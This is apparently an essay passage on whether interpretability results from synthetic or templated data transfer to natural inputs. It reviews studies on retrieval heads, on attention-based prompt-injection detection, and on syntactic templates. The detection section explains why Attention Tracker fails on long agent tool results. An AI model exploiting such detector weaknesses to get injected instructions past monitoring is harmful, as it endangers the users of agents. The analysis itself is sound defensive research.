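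Evidence from long documents is more mixed. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) trained two chat models to answer questions about contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, using real question sets and artificial versions of them. Some artificial versions stated the relevant facts in templated sentences, and the most abstract replaced language with lists or dictionaries of random strings.

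Zhao and colleagues then looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant text in the context as the model copies it into the answer. They scored each head by the share of answer tokens for which it attended most strongly to the same token in the context, and counted any head with a score above zero as a retrieval head.

On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, the Llama-3-8B model trained on real data had 129 retrieval heads, the one trained on realistic artificial data had 112, and the one trained on dictionaries had 74. About 76% of the 112 and 82% of the 74 were also retrieval heads in the real-data model. This overlap is far above chance, since 129 is about 13% of Llama's 1,024 heads. The reverse overlap is smaller, because the dictionary model's 74 heads can include at most 57% of the real-data model's 129.

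Masking retrieval heads caused an unusually large drop in performance, so these heads matter. To test whether the shared heads worked equally well, Zhao and colleagues copied their outputs from the real-data model into the models trained on artificial data. In one case, this raised a dictionary-trained model's score on real single-fact questions from 0.48 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Copying outputs from the same number of random heads raised it only to 0.50. The artificial data had trained many of the right heads, but they worked less well on real questions.

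Other cases were less clear. Zhao and colleagues made 17 such comparisons for Llama, each testing shared heads, heads found only in the real-data model, and random heads. The shared heads gave the best score in 11 and tied for best in one. In another, the shared heads lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.19, while the heads found only in the real-data model raised it to 0.37.

The study also differs from testing an IOI circuit on web text because the models being compared had different weights after training, and Zhao and colleagues identified each model's heads on its own kind of data. A difference between two sets of heads could therefore come from the training or from the test input. The real condition was not fully natural, because the researchers lengthened the MuSiQue contexts with repeated sentences such as "The grass is green."

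The heads' scores depended on the task as well as on how realistic the data was. Scores on real and artificial versions of the same task had a cosine similarity above 0.66, except for the most abstract versions of two tasks. In Llama, the similarity was only 0.44 between two real tasks, answering single-fact questions and naming the documents that support a claim. Because a mechanism can fail to transfer between two natural tasks, a failure to transfer from a template is not by itself evidence that the template's activations were abnormal.

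### Heads chosen to detect prompt injection

A clearer failure comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat as data. Attention Tracker, a detection method from 2025, relies on the idea that such instructions draw attention away from the user's request. It gives each attention head a focus score,

F = attention on the request / (attention on the request + attention on the data),

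measured from the last token of the prompt. The method selects heads whose focus drops sharply on artificial examples of attacks, then averages their scores on new inputs. Its developers reported that the same heads work across datasets.

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this claim on five models. They also tried a classifier that gives every head its own weight. The table shows the average AUROC for telling attacks from harmless inputs.

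| Test set | Heads chosen on artificial data | Heads chosen on the same dataset | All heads, weighted on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short, single messages) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (long tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AgentDojo simulates an AI agent that carries out tasks with tools, such as reading bank records. The heads chosen on artificial data performed close to chance there, and in one model their AUROC was 0.39, which is below chance. Choosing new heads by the same rule barely helped. The weighted classifier did much better, so attention still contained useful information about attacks that the original rule did not capture.

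Kawasaki and Lee found part of the reason in Qwen2-1.5B. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads attended relatively more to the request during an attack, the reverse of what the method assumes. The classifier weights learned on AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with those learned on the artificial data, compared with 0.80 between weights learned on two resamples of AgentDojo. This suggests that the selected heads did not play the same role in the agent's inputs as in the artificial data. The researchers ran no ablations, so the result concerns what the heads indicate, not whether the model depends on them.

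Kawasaki and Lee suspect that the length and structure of the inputs explain the failure. Length could contribute because of how the focus score is calculated. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 20-token request and 20 tokens of data has a focus score of 0.5. With 1,000 tokens of data, the score falls to about 0.02 without any attack. If all inputs were equally long, this would make a fixed threshold unreliable but would not affect the AUROC, which depends only on how inputs rank within a dataset. If lengths vary, however, a long harmless input can look more suspicious than a short attack.

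They did not vary length separately from content, so this explanation remains untested. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 inputs, and they come from a simulated environment, so they are more realistic than the artificial data but not natural text. Even so, the difference between 0.97 on one dataset and 0.57 on another is large enough to show that success on short, simple inputs is weak evidence of success on long ones.

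### The objection that templates are common

One could object that templated prompts are less artificial than they seem, because much of what people write follows fixed patterns. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a collection of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

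They collected such sequences from the output of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They then tagged 10 billion tokens of its pretraining corpus and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six tags. About 75% of the model's templates were on this list, compared with 34% of other sequences drawn at random. The 36 tags allow more than 2 billion sequences of six, so any pattern on the list is very common. The templates also ranked higher on the list, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the random sequences.

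Some human writing is highly patterned too. Shaib and colleagues found at least one six-tag template in 83% of human-written summaries of medical evidence, compared with 46% for film reviews and 36% for news. OLMo's pretraining corpus also contains text that seems to have been written by filling slots in a template. One passage gives the average industrial rent per square foot in a named town, then the rate for a class of building. Prompted with the start of this passage, OLMo continued with the same wording and different numbers.

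This weakens the claim that a fixed sentence pattern is unusual input for a language model. The grammar of an IOI sentence is probably not unusual, although Shaib and colleagues did not search the corpus for IOI patterns. Their evidence concerns short grammatical sequences in model output, not researchers' prompts. An IOI prompt of 14 tokens contains about nine overlapping sequences of six part-of-speech tags, and all nine could be common even if the whole sentence pattern were rare.

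Part-of-speech tags also don't record the repetition that the IOI task depends on. The sentence about Mary and John would have the same tags if Susan gave the drink. A count of common tag sequences therefore cannot measure how often a name recurs after six tokens, or how often the next word is the name that did not recur.

The frequency of a pattern also doesn't show where it occurs. If a six-token sequence is equally likely to start at any possible position in a 1,024-token context, it falls entirely within the first 14 tokens only 0.9% of the time. The pattern may appear millions of times in the training data, usually with hundreds of tokens before it. To judge whether a template is rare as an opening, researchers would need to count how often documents or training contexts begin with similar sentences.
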